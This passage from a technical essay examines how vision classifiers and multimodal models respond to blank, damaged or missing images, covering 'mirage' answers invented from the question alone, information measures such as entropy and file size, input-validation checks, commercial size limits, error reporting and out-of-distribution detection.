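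Blank images are a harder case for this definition. If a user attaches a plain white square and the model reports a melanoma, the report is a hallucination because an image was present. If the upload had failed and the model had written the same words, the report would be a mirage. The patient receives the same false diagnosis either way, and the wording of the question may have caused it in both cases.

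A prompt can also falsely state that an image is attached. When Asadi and colleagues did this, the model accepted the statement, which is a different error from inventing an attachment unprompted. The distinction describes the input well, since anyone can check whether a file was attached, but it does not establish that a separate process inside the model is responsible.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

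Asadi and colleagues suggested that models might answer from the question alone even when a real image is attached. This would not be visible in the answer, so *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi and colleagues, June 2026) tries to detect it from the numbers inside the model.

The researchers first ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in very similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected to the missing image. They set aside unclear cases. They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where a small change in wording switched the label, so that they could compare replies about the same image and nearly the same question.

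They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the internal values h at one point in the model and computes

p(mirage-like) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where w is a learned list of weights and b is an offset. If such a simple formula predicts the label, the information must be fairly accessible at that point. On radiology questions from a benchmark called VQA-RAD, probes on the main pathway between layers were right 75% of the time for the small model Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for the larger Qwen3-32B-VL. Guessing would give 50%. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy was 65% and 68% for Ovis and about 57% for Qwen.

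A classifier that used only the words in the replies mostly did worse than the probes, scoring 62% and 59% on VQA-RAD. This suggests that the probes detected more than vocabulary. But for Ovis on MedXpertQA, with only 18 training examples, the word-based classifier reached 67%, about the same as the probe.

Another kind of probe used the difference between the internal values with and without the image. On VQA-RAD, it was right 97% of the time for Ovis and 96% for Qwen. This result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had assigned the labels by comparing the replies from the same two runs. Replies that use nearly the same words are likely to have similar internal values, so the probe may largely have detected the similarity used to assign the labels.

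Ben-Levi and colleagues think that two processes produce mirages. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a false image and answers from that. To measure the textual clues, they calculated how much the question raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a prompt that asks only "What is the answer?":

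PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | empty prompt)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, the MMMU-Pro questions typically multiplied the probability by about 3.3, while the VQA-RAD questions reduced it by about a third. The text of the radiology questions was little help, but the model still produced mirage-like replies to them, so the researchers suspect a false internal image.

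The idea that the model forms a false internal image remains a hypothesis, as the researchers acknowledge. A reply could be wrong and confident without one. The model's internal state does contain some information about whether a reply would have been much the same without its image, but nobody has shown that this information reveals an imagined picture. The researchers found this signal only in the language model, not in the vision encoder or the conversion step. A false image could still form after those two stages, but the finding gives no direct support for one.

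### When the attached image is blank or unreadable

In a few informal reports from June 2026, users gave chatbots a plain white image and asked them to "restore this image". ChatGPT invented a scene, while Gemini returned a white image.

The word "restore" implies that there was once a picture to recover, just as "this X-ray" in a question implies that there is an X-ray. A white result matches the file, though a reply that there was nothing to restore would have been more helpful. These reports are too few to show that one product is generally better than the other, and producing a picture is a different task from answering a question. They do show that checking whether an image arrived, which would catch a failed upload, is not enough to prevent an invented scene.

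Training a model to object when an image is missing may not help with blank images, because a white square still supplies a full set of image tokens. But those tokens may represent the whiteness accurately, which would give the model evidence against the question's premise that it would lack if there were no image. Neither Phantom-0 nor the CharXiv tests include blank files, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

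Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model is probably not using the image. A developer could extend this test to blank images by sending each of many questions with the real picture, with a white one and with none. A detailed diagnosis that stays the same in all three cases must come more from the question than from the picture. In a companion study, the researchers built this kind of comparison into a system of several models for heart images and report that it reduced the rate of mirages to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy. The extra runs increase the computation needed for every answer.

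Damaged files may be the most dangerous unreadable images. An application might count the attachment, fail to decode it, and then send the question with a line saying that there is one image. That would accidentally reproduce the prompt that Asadi and colleagues used to get invented diagnoses from models. A badly blurred photograph, by contrast, contains some real evidence, so a cautious partial answer may be right. A model might correctly report a dark patch on the skin but take "melanoma" from the question. A test that checks only whether the model mentions a missing image would not distinguish the observation from the diagnosis taken from the question.

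## How much information a label needs

The "insufficient information" error that Cummaudo and colleagues recommended would require a minimum-information rule, which sets how much an image must contain before a classifier may label it. The argument for such a rule has four steps:

1. Only evidence in an image can justify a label for that image.
2. Some images contain too little evidence to justify any of the available labels.
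3. Software can detect the shortage by measuring how much information an image contains.
4. A classifier should therefore refuse to label any image that falls below a set minimum.

The first step holds for any label that a service presents as a reading of the image. The factory camera's black frame is not a counterexample, because although "sound" is the best guess when most parts are sound, that guess comes from production records, not the frame. It is also easy to accept that some images contain too little evidence. White may slightly favour "polar bear" over "goldfish", but a white pixel can't single out one class from 1,000. The claim about measurement is much harder to defend.

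### Entropy and file size

The usual measure of information is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. It gives, in bits, how hard it is to predict which of several outcomes will occur. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁ to p_n, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_n log₂ p_n)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 equally likely classes has an entropy of log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits.

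Software usually applies the formula to a single greyscale image by counting how often each brightness level occurs and treating the shares as probabilities. An all-white image scores 0 bits per pixel, because one level has a share of 1. An image that is half black and half white scores 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally often scores 8.

Larkin (2016), in *Reflections on Shannon Information*, points out that this measure ignores where the pixels are. Random static and a smooth gradient from black to white can have the same entropy. Shuffling the pixels of a dog photograph would make the dog unrecognizable without changing the entropy.

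An image's compressed file size depends on how its pixels are arranged. A lossless format such as PNG predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the errors. A white image of 224 × 224 pixels shrinks from 150,528 bytes to a few hundred. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use compressed size as an upper limit on an image's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it. No algorithm can compute that length in general. Larkin notes that flipping or rotating an image changes its compressed size, although the content stays the same.

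A compressor can't predict the random pixels in static, so a full-colour image of 50,176 of them needs about 1.2 million bits. Serrà and colleagues treat plain colours and static as the two extremes of complexity, and a classifier has nothing to recognise in either. A minimum file size would reject a plain image but accept static. Adding a maximum would catch the static, but it could also reject photographs of gravel or foliage, which compress badly too.

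File size is also a poor guide to how familiar an image is. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) compares images' compressed sizes with the probabilities assigned by PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is based on the data it was trained on. Images with the same compressed size got widely different probabilities.

In low light, an image's entropy can rise even as the image holds less evidence of what was photographed. Brightening a photograph taken in near darkness also amplifies its noise, which raises the entropy and makes the file larger. *Scotopic Visual Recognition* (2015), a paper on recognising objects in low light, instead measures an image's information by the average number of photons that reach each pixel. That is a better measure of how well the sensor could record the scene, but a blank white wall also reflects many photons, so a high count doesn't show that the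 image contains anything to label.

### What one pixel can hold

An ordinary colour pixel has three 8-bit values, so it can hold up to 24 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits. If photographers agreed on a different colour for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, a single pixel would be enough to identify the class. A classifier therefore can't justify rejecting a one-pixel image on the grounds that it holds too few bits.

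Photographers have no such code, so most of a pixel's 24 bits say nothing about the class. The part that does is called mutual information. If X is the image and Y is its class,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the image, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose an image is equally likely to show an aeroplane or a goldfish, and only one of its pixels is visible. If that pixel is blue in 80% of aeroplane photographs and 20% of goldfish photographs, seeing blue makes an aeroplane 80% likely, and seeing any other colour makes a goldfish 80% likely. Either way, the uncertainty about the class falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so learning whether the pixel is blue provides 0.28 bits of information. It would provide none if blue were equally common in both classes.

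The table shows, by the same arithmetic, how far uncertainty would have to fall to justify each score. It assumes that all classes were equally likely at first and that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes.

| Score for the top class | 2 classes | 20 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 1.2 bits | 4.0 bits |
| 0.95 | 0.71 bits | 3.8 bits | 9.2 bits |

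A pixel whose colour narrowed 1,000 classes to 100 equally likely ones would provide 3.3 bits of information about the class. That is a lot for one pixel, but it would justify a score of only 0.01 for each remaining class. An image of static contains 1.2 million bits but provides no information about the class, because a random process generated it independently of any class.

Searston, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *How Low Can You Go?*, found a similar gap between the two kinds of information in an experiment with people. They reduced paintings and photographs of birds and faces to one pixel each, then enlarged each pixel into a coloured square. Fifty students studied sets of 12 squares, then tried to tell old squares from new ones. They scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another 50 students saw two squares at a time and judged whether the original images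 came from the same category, such as hawks or owls. They scored 0.53, and two statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether that was better than chance.

A pixel's colour therefore helped people recognise a particular image but gave them almost no information about its category. Identifying the category is the harder task, since the score reached only 0.73 even at 128 × 128 pixels. The students also compared two categories at a time, which requires far less information than choosing among 1,000.

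### Information that a model can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message, which in principle reveals as much about an opponent's plans as the plain text does. In practice, hardly anyone can use it. They therefore define usable information for a chosen family of models, V:

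I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

Both terms measure how badly the best model in the family predicts the class, first without the image and then with it. If the family includes every possible function, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information, which no processing can increase. With a more limited family, decrypting a message or extracting features from an image can increase the usable information. So the same photograph can contain enough usable information for one classifier and too little for another.

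*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of this measure for a single example:

log₂ (probability of the correct class with the image / probability without it)

Suppose someone photographs a goldfish with the lens cap on, and a classifier with 1,000 classes gives "microwave oven" a score of 0.957. If the other classes share the rest equally, "goldfish" gets about 0.000043. A model that received no image would give "goldfish" 0.001. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first goldfish score to the second is about −4.5 bits. The negative value means the classifier would have done better by ignoring the image.

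This calculation describes the harm in a confident label on a black frame better than entropy or file size does. But it requires the correct class, so a service can't use it to decide whether to label a new image. A developer could use it on test images with known labels to find out when the image no longer improves a particular model's predictions.

### The smallest images that keep the right label

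Another approach is to remove information from photographs until a classifier fails. Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020), in *Laconic Image Classification*, did this with four networks trained on ImageNet. They used 300 photographs, 15 from each of 20 broad classes such as "dog", "fungus" and "vehicle", and reduced each one in three ways, separately and in combination:

- Cropping replaced rows and columns at the edges with a neutral colour.
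- Colour reduction rounded the pixel values to fewer levels.
- Resolution reduction shrank the image to fewer pixels.

The software applied small reductions as long as the label stayed correct and backtracked when the label became wrong. Cropping and combined reductions allowed too many possibilities to try them all, so it used an approximate search for those.

Carrasco and colleagues needed a single scale for comparing a cropped image with a blurry one. They chose PNG file size because the format is lossless, supports colour and is widely available. They also considered a more theoretical entropy measure proposed by Larkin, but it handled only one colour channel. They compared PNG sizes only between versions of the same image, so the measure's quirks matter less.

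On average, the best network still classified images correctly with 2% to 6% of their original information, though it didn't necessarily use all of what was left. If an original photograph takes up 300,000 bytes as a PNG, 2% of that is 48,000 bits, while choosing among 20 equally likely classes takes 4.3 bits. Nearly all the information measured by PNG size is irrelevant to the label, even in an image that the software has reduced as far as it can. The 2% to 6% range also refers to correct labels, not confident ones.

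A search like this can succeed by chance, because a network may happen to give a blank image the right label. Carrasco and colleagues therefore required the network to label every image between the original and the reduced one correctly. This excludes cases where the right label disappears and later returns by chance, but it would not exclude every chance match. If a network labels blank images as birds by default, a photograph of a bird could keep the correct label until it is blank.

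People needed a different procedure because someone who has seen the original image will remember it. They started with the central pixel and added information until they thought they could name the class. They needed 54% to 59% as much information as the best network when only colour or only resolution varied, and 143% as much when the images were cropped. The human figures are less certain because people added information in coarse steps and seemed to struggle with the more complicated controls for cropping.

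Carrasco and colleagues then showed each network's smallest images to people and to the other networks. People did worst on the images from the best network with all three reductions combined, but still classified 74% of them correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 11.7% of the same images correctly, and the weakest network 1%. Unlike the scattered pixels that Carter and colleagues selected, these images usually contained something a person could recognise. The other networks were bound to fail on some images, because each image was at the limit for the network that produced it. Even so, a file size that was enough for one network was often too small for another.

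The limit also varies from image to image. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes, from 2 × 2 pixels up to the full 32 × 32. Each network was trained to find the most informative patches in a picture and assign it to one of ten classes. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the correct class fell by more than 0.5 between one patch size and the next. The size at which this happened varied widely, even among pictures of the same class. A picture may therefore have a fairly sharp limit, but a developer would have to run the network on many versions of the picture to find it.

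### When one row of pixels changes the answer

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) found in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier's reliability can change erratically as an image loses information. A minimum information requirement would be most useful if reliability fell steadily. They built on research into "minimal images", the smallest parts of a photograph that people can still recognise. If a minimal image is cropped slightly, far fewer people recognise the object.

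To look for similar drops in networks, they tested three networks on every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. A result counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions. They then moved each region by one pixel or made its sides two pixels shorter, and checked whether the result changed.

When a region's sides were 20% as long as the photograph's shorter side, at least one way of shrinking it changed ResNet's result in almost 8% of cases. When the sides were 80% as long, this happened in almost 2% of cases. On a photograph 375 pixels high, a 20% region is 75 pixels wide, and shrinking it removes about 5% of its pixels. Such changes affected people much less than the networks. When separate groups saw the two versions of 40 regions, their success rates differed by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence differed by 56%.

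Slightly moving or shrinking a region corrected wrong results about as often as it introduced errors. Moving a region by one pixel hardly affects how much information it contains, and shrinking it slightly removes only a little, so no minimum number of bits or pixels could reliably separate correct results from wrong ones. Srivastava and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network on cropped images, but many unstable regions remained.

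These regions contain far more information than a blank image. A minimum information requirement might still catch images with almost nothing in them, but an image that passes could have too little evidence for its label. Even a low minimum can reject images that are easy to recognise, such as a simple black arrow on a white background, which compresses very well.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that, after a model has labelled an image, a check could measure how much of the image the label needed. The check would compare the size of the minimal sufficient pixel set with the sizes for earlier correct and incorrect labels. For one large model, EVA Giant, correct labels needed 5.2% of the image on average and incorrect ones 6.5%, so the check would probably miss many errors. It might work better on a blank image. The label for a mean-grey image would need no pixels, because the method replaces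 hidden pixels with the same grey, and an empty set would be easy to flag, though the result for a white image would be less predictable.

### When a blank image is the answer

Some published rules for blank images measure something simpler than information. A patent abstract on PatentAlert describes a system that finds the edges in an image, calculates an "edge ratio" and identifies the image as blank if the ratio does not exceed a threshold. Static would easily pass this test. The image-processing software rms-nav treats an image as blank if its brightest pixel is below a set value, which works for black frames but not white pages.

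Both rules also return "blank" as a result, which is different from refusing to answer. In *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026), a small classifier learns three classes: "blank", "cup" and "pen". A rule that rejected every blank image would prevent this classifier from correctly labeling one of its three classes.

For some tasks, a uniform image provides all the information needed to choose the label. Suppose 10% of scanned pages are blank. Before each scan, the uncertainty about whether the page is blank is 0.47 bits, and a clean white image removes all of it. The image's own entropy is zero, so a rule that rejects low-entropy images would reject exactly the images that a blank-page detector is meant to find.

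If a security camera's picture suddenly turns black, someone may have covered the lens, and software that discards the frame as uninformative would miss this sign of tampering. The frame doesn't contain enough information to tell a covered lens from a failed sensor or a dark room, but it contains enough to support the label "no view".

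## Checks made before the model runs

No measure of information can settle which images deserve a label, but cruder tests can catch many blank and broken files. Input validation means running explicit checks on a file or its pixels before anyone uses the model's answer. A workable order is:

1. Confirm that the file arrived and decodes completely. This catches failed uploads, cut-off downloads and web error pages saved under a picture's name.
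2. Merge any transparency with a fixed background. This catches pictures that look different to a person and to the model.
3. Check the original width and height, before any resizing. This catches single-pixel spacers and tracking markers.
4. Measure how much the pixels vary, then measure again on the grid the model will receive. This catches plain pictures, including those that became plain during preprocessing.
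5. Check that the picture is of the expected type. This catches static, "image not available" graphics and an X-ray of a foot sent to a chest classifier.

The order matters because resizing destroys the evidence about size, and a file that does not decode has no pixels to measure.

### Confirming that a picture arrived

A program that skips the first check can itself create blank images. *Layer-Wise Gate-Controlled Prompt Truncation in a Multimodal Chest X-Ray Classifier* (Lei, Li and Shu, 2026) describes a model that classifies chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, using both the image and the radiologist's written report. If the software cannot read an image, it substitutes a black one and continues. The model's normalisation converts black to about −3.8 for red, −3.7 for green and −2.8 for blue, so a failed read reaches the network as a strong uniform signal. The surviving records do not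 show how often this happened.

The model's accuracy would not reveal failed image reads either. Lei and colleagues derived the "normal" and "abnormal" labels partly from the same report text that the model receives, so it could label a patient correctly from the words alone, much as multimodal models answer benchmark questions without the pictures. Its best validation accuracy, 90%, is possible whether no reads failed or many did. Stopping at the error, or at least counting it, would have shown whether any reads failed.

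A damaged image file can still open without an error, because many image libraries read only the header at first, which gives the width and height. *Summoning Demons* (2017), a study of security bugs in machine-learning software, suggests a "render check" that forces the library to load the whole picture before any other processing. The researchers had found JPG files that crashed OpenCV, a widely used image library, and others that it rendered only partly, which led to inconsistent labels. Flickr's own rendering software accepted six of the files that crashed OpenCV. One decoder can evidently accept a file that breaks another, so the check should use the same decoder as the classifier.

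An application that forwards pictures to a multimodal model may also leave a valid file out of the request. The program should count the decoded pictures in the final request and stop if the number is wrong. If its prompt template includes a line such as "Number of attachments: 1", it should take the number from that count, not from the user's upload form, because Asadi and colleagues found that this line made models much more likely to answer questions about a missing image. A checksum, a short number computed from a file's bytes, lets the sender and receiver confirm that they hold the same file, but it doesn't show whether the file contains a usable picture.

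### One background for people and models

Most classifiers discard transparency, while image viewers blend transparent areas with a background that varies by program. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found that backgrounds also differ among video players. Most put black behind a transparent video, YouTube and Google Drive use grey, and the iPhone's Photos app uses white. Vimeo uses white for the small preview and black during playback. The researchers made videos that showed people one scene and gave the software another. These fooled all five object detectors they tested, as well as Google's multimodal model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

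The remedy is to merge the image with one background color, discard the transparency values, and give that same copy to the model and to anyone who reviews its answer. The choice of color matters because a black logo on a transparent background disappears when merged with black. The software can try white before rejecting such a file as blank.

The variation check must run after this step. *Transparent Image Layer Diffusion using Latent Transparency* describes software that fills invisible pixels with blurred copies of nearby colours, to avoid hard edges that could cause artefacts. A check on the stored colours would count this detail as variation, although no viewer displays it.

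### A worked example

Suppose a developer requires at least 64 pixels on each side and a standard deviation of at least 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Both limits are only illustrations. The standard deviation measures how far pixel values typically lie from their average:

standard deviation = √(average of (pixel value − mean)²)

| File | Size check | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1, white | Fails | Not measured | Refuse |
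| 1000 × 1000, white | Passes | 0 | Refuse |
| 1000 × 1000, random static | Passes | About 74 | Accept |
| 1000 × 1000, black with 50 white stars | Passes | About 1.8 | Refuse |

The single pixel would also have failed the variation check, but "too small" is a more useful explanation for the sender. Static contains nothing to recognise, but it passes the size check and its deviation is far above the minimum, so only the check on the type of picture can reject it.

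The check wrongly rejects the night sky. If each star is one pixel, white pixels make up 0.00005 of the picture, and the deviation is 255 × √(0.00005 × 0.99995), or about 1.8, which is below the limit of 2. The picture would need at least 62 stars to pass. Lowering the limit to 1 would admit a sky with as few as 16 stars, but a limit of 2 is already too low to reject some blank pages. If uneven lighting makes a scan of an empty sheet fade steadily from 255 at one edge to 245 at the other, the scan passes with a deviation of 2.9.

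No single threshold prevents both errors, but a developer can reduce them by testing the equipment that will supply the real pictures. The developer can scan empty pages and take photographs with the lens cap on, then compare the deviations of these images with those of pictures the classifier should accept. The size limit also needs to be checked against acceptable pictures. For example, a minimum of 64 pixels per side would reject every 32 × 32-pixel photograph in CIFAR-10, though networks label these with about 95% accuracy.

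For colour pictures, it is safer to compute the deviation separately for red, green and blue and use the largest. A check on a greyscale version can mistake a two-colour picture for a blank one. For example, if half a picture is pure red and the other half is a medium green with values of 0, 130 and 0, a common conversion formula turns both halves into the same grey, 76. Pooling the three colours into one list causes the opposite error, because a plain red picture then has a deviation of 120 and passes as not blank.

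### Checking again after preprocessing

A picture can pass the first variation check and still be blank when it reaches the model. For example, a 1000 × 1000 scan might be white apart from a page number near the bottom edge. If the number covers 300 black pixels, the standard deviation is 4.4, which is enough to pass. ResNet-50's usual resizing and cropping then cuts about 62 of the original pixels from each side, which removes the page number and leaves the network with a pure white image.

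Programming mistakes can have a similar effect. For example, dividing the colour values by 255 twice turns a photograph with a deviation of 50 into a nearly black picture with a deviation of 0.2. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) examines similar mistakes in phone apps that run classifiers. One common network expects values between −1 and 1 and another expects values between 0 and 1. Supplying the wrong range produces no error message, and the network receives a washed-out picture that it partly recognises.

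A variation check would miss that washed-out picture, since halving a deviation of 50 still leaves 25. It would also miss swapped red and blue values. Qiu and colleagues instead recorded the numbers at each stage on the phone, ran the same pictures through a trusted version of the software, and compared the two sets of records. Developers needed fewer than 15 lines of code, and recording took at most 3 milliseconds a frame. Correcting the faults improved accuracy by up to 30%. This gain shows the value of checking what a model receives, but the test pictures were ordinary, so it doesn't show how many false labels on blank images such a check prevents.

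The second check should have its own limit, because shrinking a picture can lower its deviation. When software shrinks the starry sky from 1000 pixels on each side to 256 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 15 old ones. A star fades from 255 to about 17, and the picture's deviation falls from 1.8 to about 0.5. The shrunken picture would need more than 900 stars to reach a deviation of 2. If a picture fails only the second check, the original contains detail, but little of it is left for the model. Asking the sender for another copy would not help, but cutting the original into tiles and classifying each at full resolution might.

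Customers of a hosted service cannot run this second check, because they never receive the resized picture. On request, Amazon's Rekognition returns scores from 0 to 100 for brightness, sharpness and contrast, with or without labels. A low contrast score might serve as a warning, but the customer would first have to send some blank files to see how those files score.

### Checking the type of picture in medicine

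Blank files turn up in hospital data. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes a raw collection that included noisy pictures, solid black or white ones, extremely dark or bright ones, and pictures that were not chest X-rays at all. The researchers used Fastdup to find outliers and removed about 6% of the collection, only part of which was blank. Most files did not record whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the side, so the researchers also trained a classifier to tell the two apart. It was right 99.4% of the time on patients it had not seen, but it could not have replaced the search for outliers because it had to label every image as one view or the other.

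A system can also run such checks on every new picture. *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-month test of a chest X-ray system in a Vietnamese provincial hospital. The system first read two tags in each file and passed on only X-rays whose recorded body part was the chest or thorax. The tags were sometimes wrong, so a small network then estimated whether the picture was a chest X-ray taken from back to front, the only view the diagnostic model had learned. If the estimate was 0.5 or less, the system marked the image as invalid instead of returning a diagnosis.

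This filter had an F1 score of 0.980 on 4,192 test pictures. That means it wrongly admitted or wrongly rejected about four pictures for every 100 X-rays it correctly admitted. The diagnostic model's own F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 in the hospital. The hospital test was never run without the filter, so the filter's effect on the diagnoses is unknown.

Filters like this learn from examples of unsuitable pictures, which may not include blank ones. The hospital filter's examples were side views and other body parts. *A free web service for fast COVID-19 classification of chest X-Ray images* (2020) describes a filter whose rejected examples were 5,000 rotated chest X-rays, 730 X-rays of other body parts and 10,000 pictures from standard photograph collections that were not X-rays. Either filter might well reject a white square, but each is a two-class classifier and could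 confidently label the square valid. Checking first whether the pixel values vary takes almost no computation and removes that risk for uniform files. Developers can also screen inputs with learned detectors of unfamiliar images.

### Cameras

A check on a camera feed can use earlier frames, which a single upload doesn't have. If a camera's frames normally have a deviation of about 40, a sudden drop to 1 should raise an alarm. But a camera that always points at the night sky may have a deviation near 1.8 on every clear night. Comparing each frame with the same camera's recent frames separates these cases better than using one limit for all cameras.

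Amazon's advice for cameras is about keeping images legible and does not address blank frames. It recommends adjusting the zoom so that faces are at least 50 × 50 pixels. The *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* state that Amazon has not tested its video analysis on black-and-white or infrared footage or in extreme lighting. That leaves out many cameras at night, when nearly black frames are most common. Neither the camera advice nor the FAQs give a measured effect for any check on incoming frames.

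### Minimum sizes in commercial services

Companies publish both sizes that they require and sizes that they merely recommend. Only a requirement can stop a one-pixel file.

| Service | Required minimum | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | None stated | 640 × 480 for labels |
| Amazon Rekognition | 80 pixels in both dimensions | 640 × 480 or more |
| Microsoft Image Analysis | More than 50 × 50 | None stated with the requirement |
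| Oracle Vision | 32 × 32 | None stated with the requirement |
| Sightengine | 8 pixels in both dimensions | No downscaling below 300 × 300 |

Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* calls 640 × 480 a minimum, but its heading describes the dimensions as recommendations, and it adds that smaller sizes can work with lower accuracy. The limit it describes as producing an error is the maximum file size of 20 megabytes. Sightengine, which sells image moderation, separates required from recommended dimensions most clearly. Its *What are the acceptable / recommended image dimensions?* says that the company rejects any image under 8 pixels wide or high, but only advises against shrinking images below 300 × 300.

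These limits also help identify which company's service labelled a single white pixel in the study by Cummaudo and colleagues. If Amazon and Microsoft already enforced their minimums in 2018 and 2019, both would have refused the file, leaving only Google. The pixel's lowest score, 51%, is weaker evidence against Amazon than it first seemed, because Amazon's FAQ gives the default cut-off as 50%, not 55%.

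A 1000 × 1000 white square would pass all of the minimum-size checks, and customers can bypass them by accident. In a question on Microsoft's forum, *"Input data is not a valid image" when given an image*, a developer posted code that stretches any side shorter than 50 pixels to 50 before sending the picture. Because the code adjusts width and height separately, it would distort a 10 × 400 strip into a 50 × 400 one and enlarge a single white pixel into a 50 × 50 white square.

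Microsoft plans to retire the Image Analysis API, which has the 50-pixel minimum, on 25 September 2028. The replacements it suggests include SigLIP, a Google model that matches pictures with text. Customers who run a model like that themselves will have to set their own minimum.

### Guidance on input quality

Official guidance helps more with what to tell users when a classifier rejects an image than with when to reject one. In an example from NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a bird classifier gives one reply for an apple and another for a blurred bird. By the same reasoning, a blank image should get its own reply. But the example gives no minimum image size or test for blankness, so the developer must choose these limits.

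Companies give more practical advice, mostly about poor photographs. Microsoft warns that resolution, light and contrast can affect accuracy, and tells customers to test its service on their own pictures before a large rollout. It also suggests sending low-confidence captions for further review. Amazon sells a service in which people check predictions that score below a chosen threshold. Neither approach would catch a false label that scores 95% on a blank image, because high-scoring predictions skip review. Amazon also lets customers send reviewers a random sample of predictions, which could catch some of these errors, but a small sample would catch only a small share.

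### What to return

If a program has sent a file by mistake, returning an error works well, as long as the error gives the reason. "Image is 1 × 1 pixel; the minimum is 64 × 64" lets a developer find the fault at once. By contrast, Oracle's *Pretrained Models* documents that a picture under 32 × 32 pixels produces "500 Internal error occurred", which looks like a fault in Oracle's own system. A program that receives this error may keep resending the same file, even though it will fail every time.

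Existing error lists have gaps. Microsoft's *Computer Vision API (v3.2)* gives its thumbnail function separate codes for an invalid format, an invalid size and an unsupported image. AWS's *DetectLabels* lists an error for pictures that are too large but none for pictures that are too small. None of these codes is for blank images. The developer on Microsoft's forum received "Input data is not a valid image" for a picture of 59 × 93 pixels, which was above the minimum size, and had to guess the cause. West had the same difficulty with Google's "bad image data" error. A separate code for each failed check would avoid this, and the response could also include the measured value and the limit.

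An empty list of labels is appropriate when the service has examined a valid picture and found nothing to report. But a blank scan and a photograph of an unusual object whose labels all scored below the cut-off would both produce an empty list. Adding a reason, such as "no visible variation", distinguishes the two. If "blank" is one of the labels, the variation check can assign it.

When a person is waiting, the most helpful reply is often a request for a new image, such as "The picture is completely black. Is the lens covered?" This works for someone photographing a receipt. If the file comes from an archive of old scans whose originals no longer exist, the software should mark it as unlabelled and continue to the next one.

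A silent default label is worse than any of these, because it can be mistaken for a real result. Suppose a hospital processes 1,000 scans, 20 of them fail to load, and the software records those 20 as "normal". If one patient in ten has an abnormality, about two sick patients have received a false all-clear, and nobody can tell which records came from the failed scans. If the software had reported errors instead, staff could have repeated those scans. A default that raises a false alarm also does harm, as in the program that treated every failure of OpenAI's moderation service as forbidden content.

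### Logging refusals

A useful log entry records the time, the version of the app that sent the file, the file's format, size in bytes and checksum, the image's original width and height, and its deviation before and after preprocessing. It should also include the check that failed and the limit used, because developers will change the limits later. The image may be private, especially in medicine, and developers can often find the cause from the measurements alone. A run of decoding failures from one version of an app suggests a faulty upload, while hundreds of refusals with the same checksum suggest a placeholder graphic.

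Someone should also look at a sample of the refused pictures, because even a good check can refuse many real ones. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 uploads are blank, and that the checks catch 95% of the blanks and wrongly refuse 0.5% of the rest. They will refuse 950 blank pictures and 495 real ones, so about a third of the refusals are mistakes. The other 50 blanks will get through, so the reviewer also needs a sample of the accepted pictures to look for them.

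## Detectors that reject unfamiliar images

A variation check rejects a white page but accepts static, and it would also accept a holiday photograph sent to a chest X-ray classifier. A developer needs an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to catch those images. It scores each image for familiarity and rejects those that score too low. Researchers mostly design these detectors to spot unknown animals and objects. Some detectors that do well on photographs accept every black image they receive, even though a blank image looks nothing like a photograph and should be easier to reject.

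### Setting the threshold

The developer sets the threshold using only images that the classifier should accept. With 1,000 such photographs, the developer sorts them by score and places the threshold just above the 50 lowest, so that 950 pass. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives an example in which the score was the classifier's top confidence and the threshold was 0.38 for both a vision transformer and ResNet-50. Either detector would reject a picture whose best label scored 0.37.

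Researchers then test the detector on unfamiliar images and report the share that it wrongly accepts:

false positive rate = unfamiliar images accepted / unfamiliar images tested

Detectors are usually measured by their false positive rate when they accept 95% of familiar images. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is a blank or irrelevant image that the detector accepts and the classifier labels. Lower is better, and a detector that scored images at random would get 95%.

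### Scores taken from the classifier's output

The simplest detector rejects an image if its highest softmax score is low, on the assumption that this score is lower for images unlike the network's training data. It needs no extra training, and researchers use it as the baseline for other methods.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant, T, before applying softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

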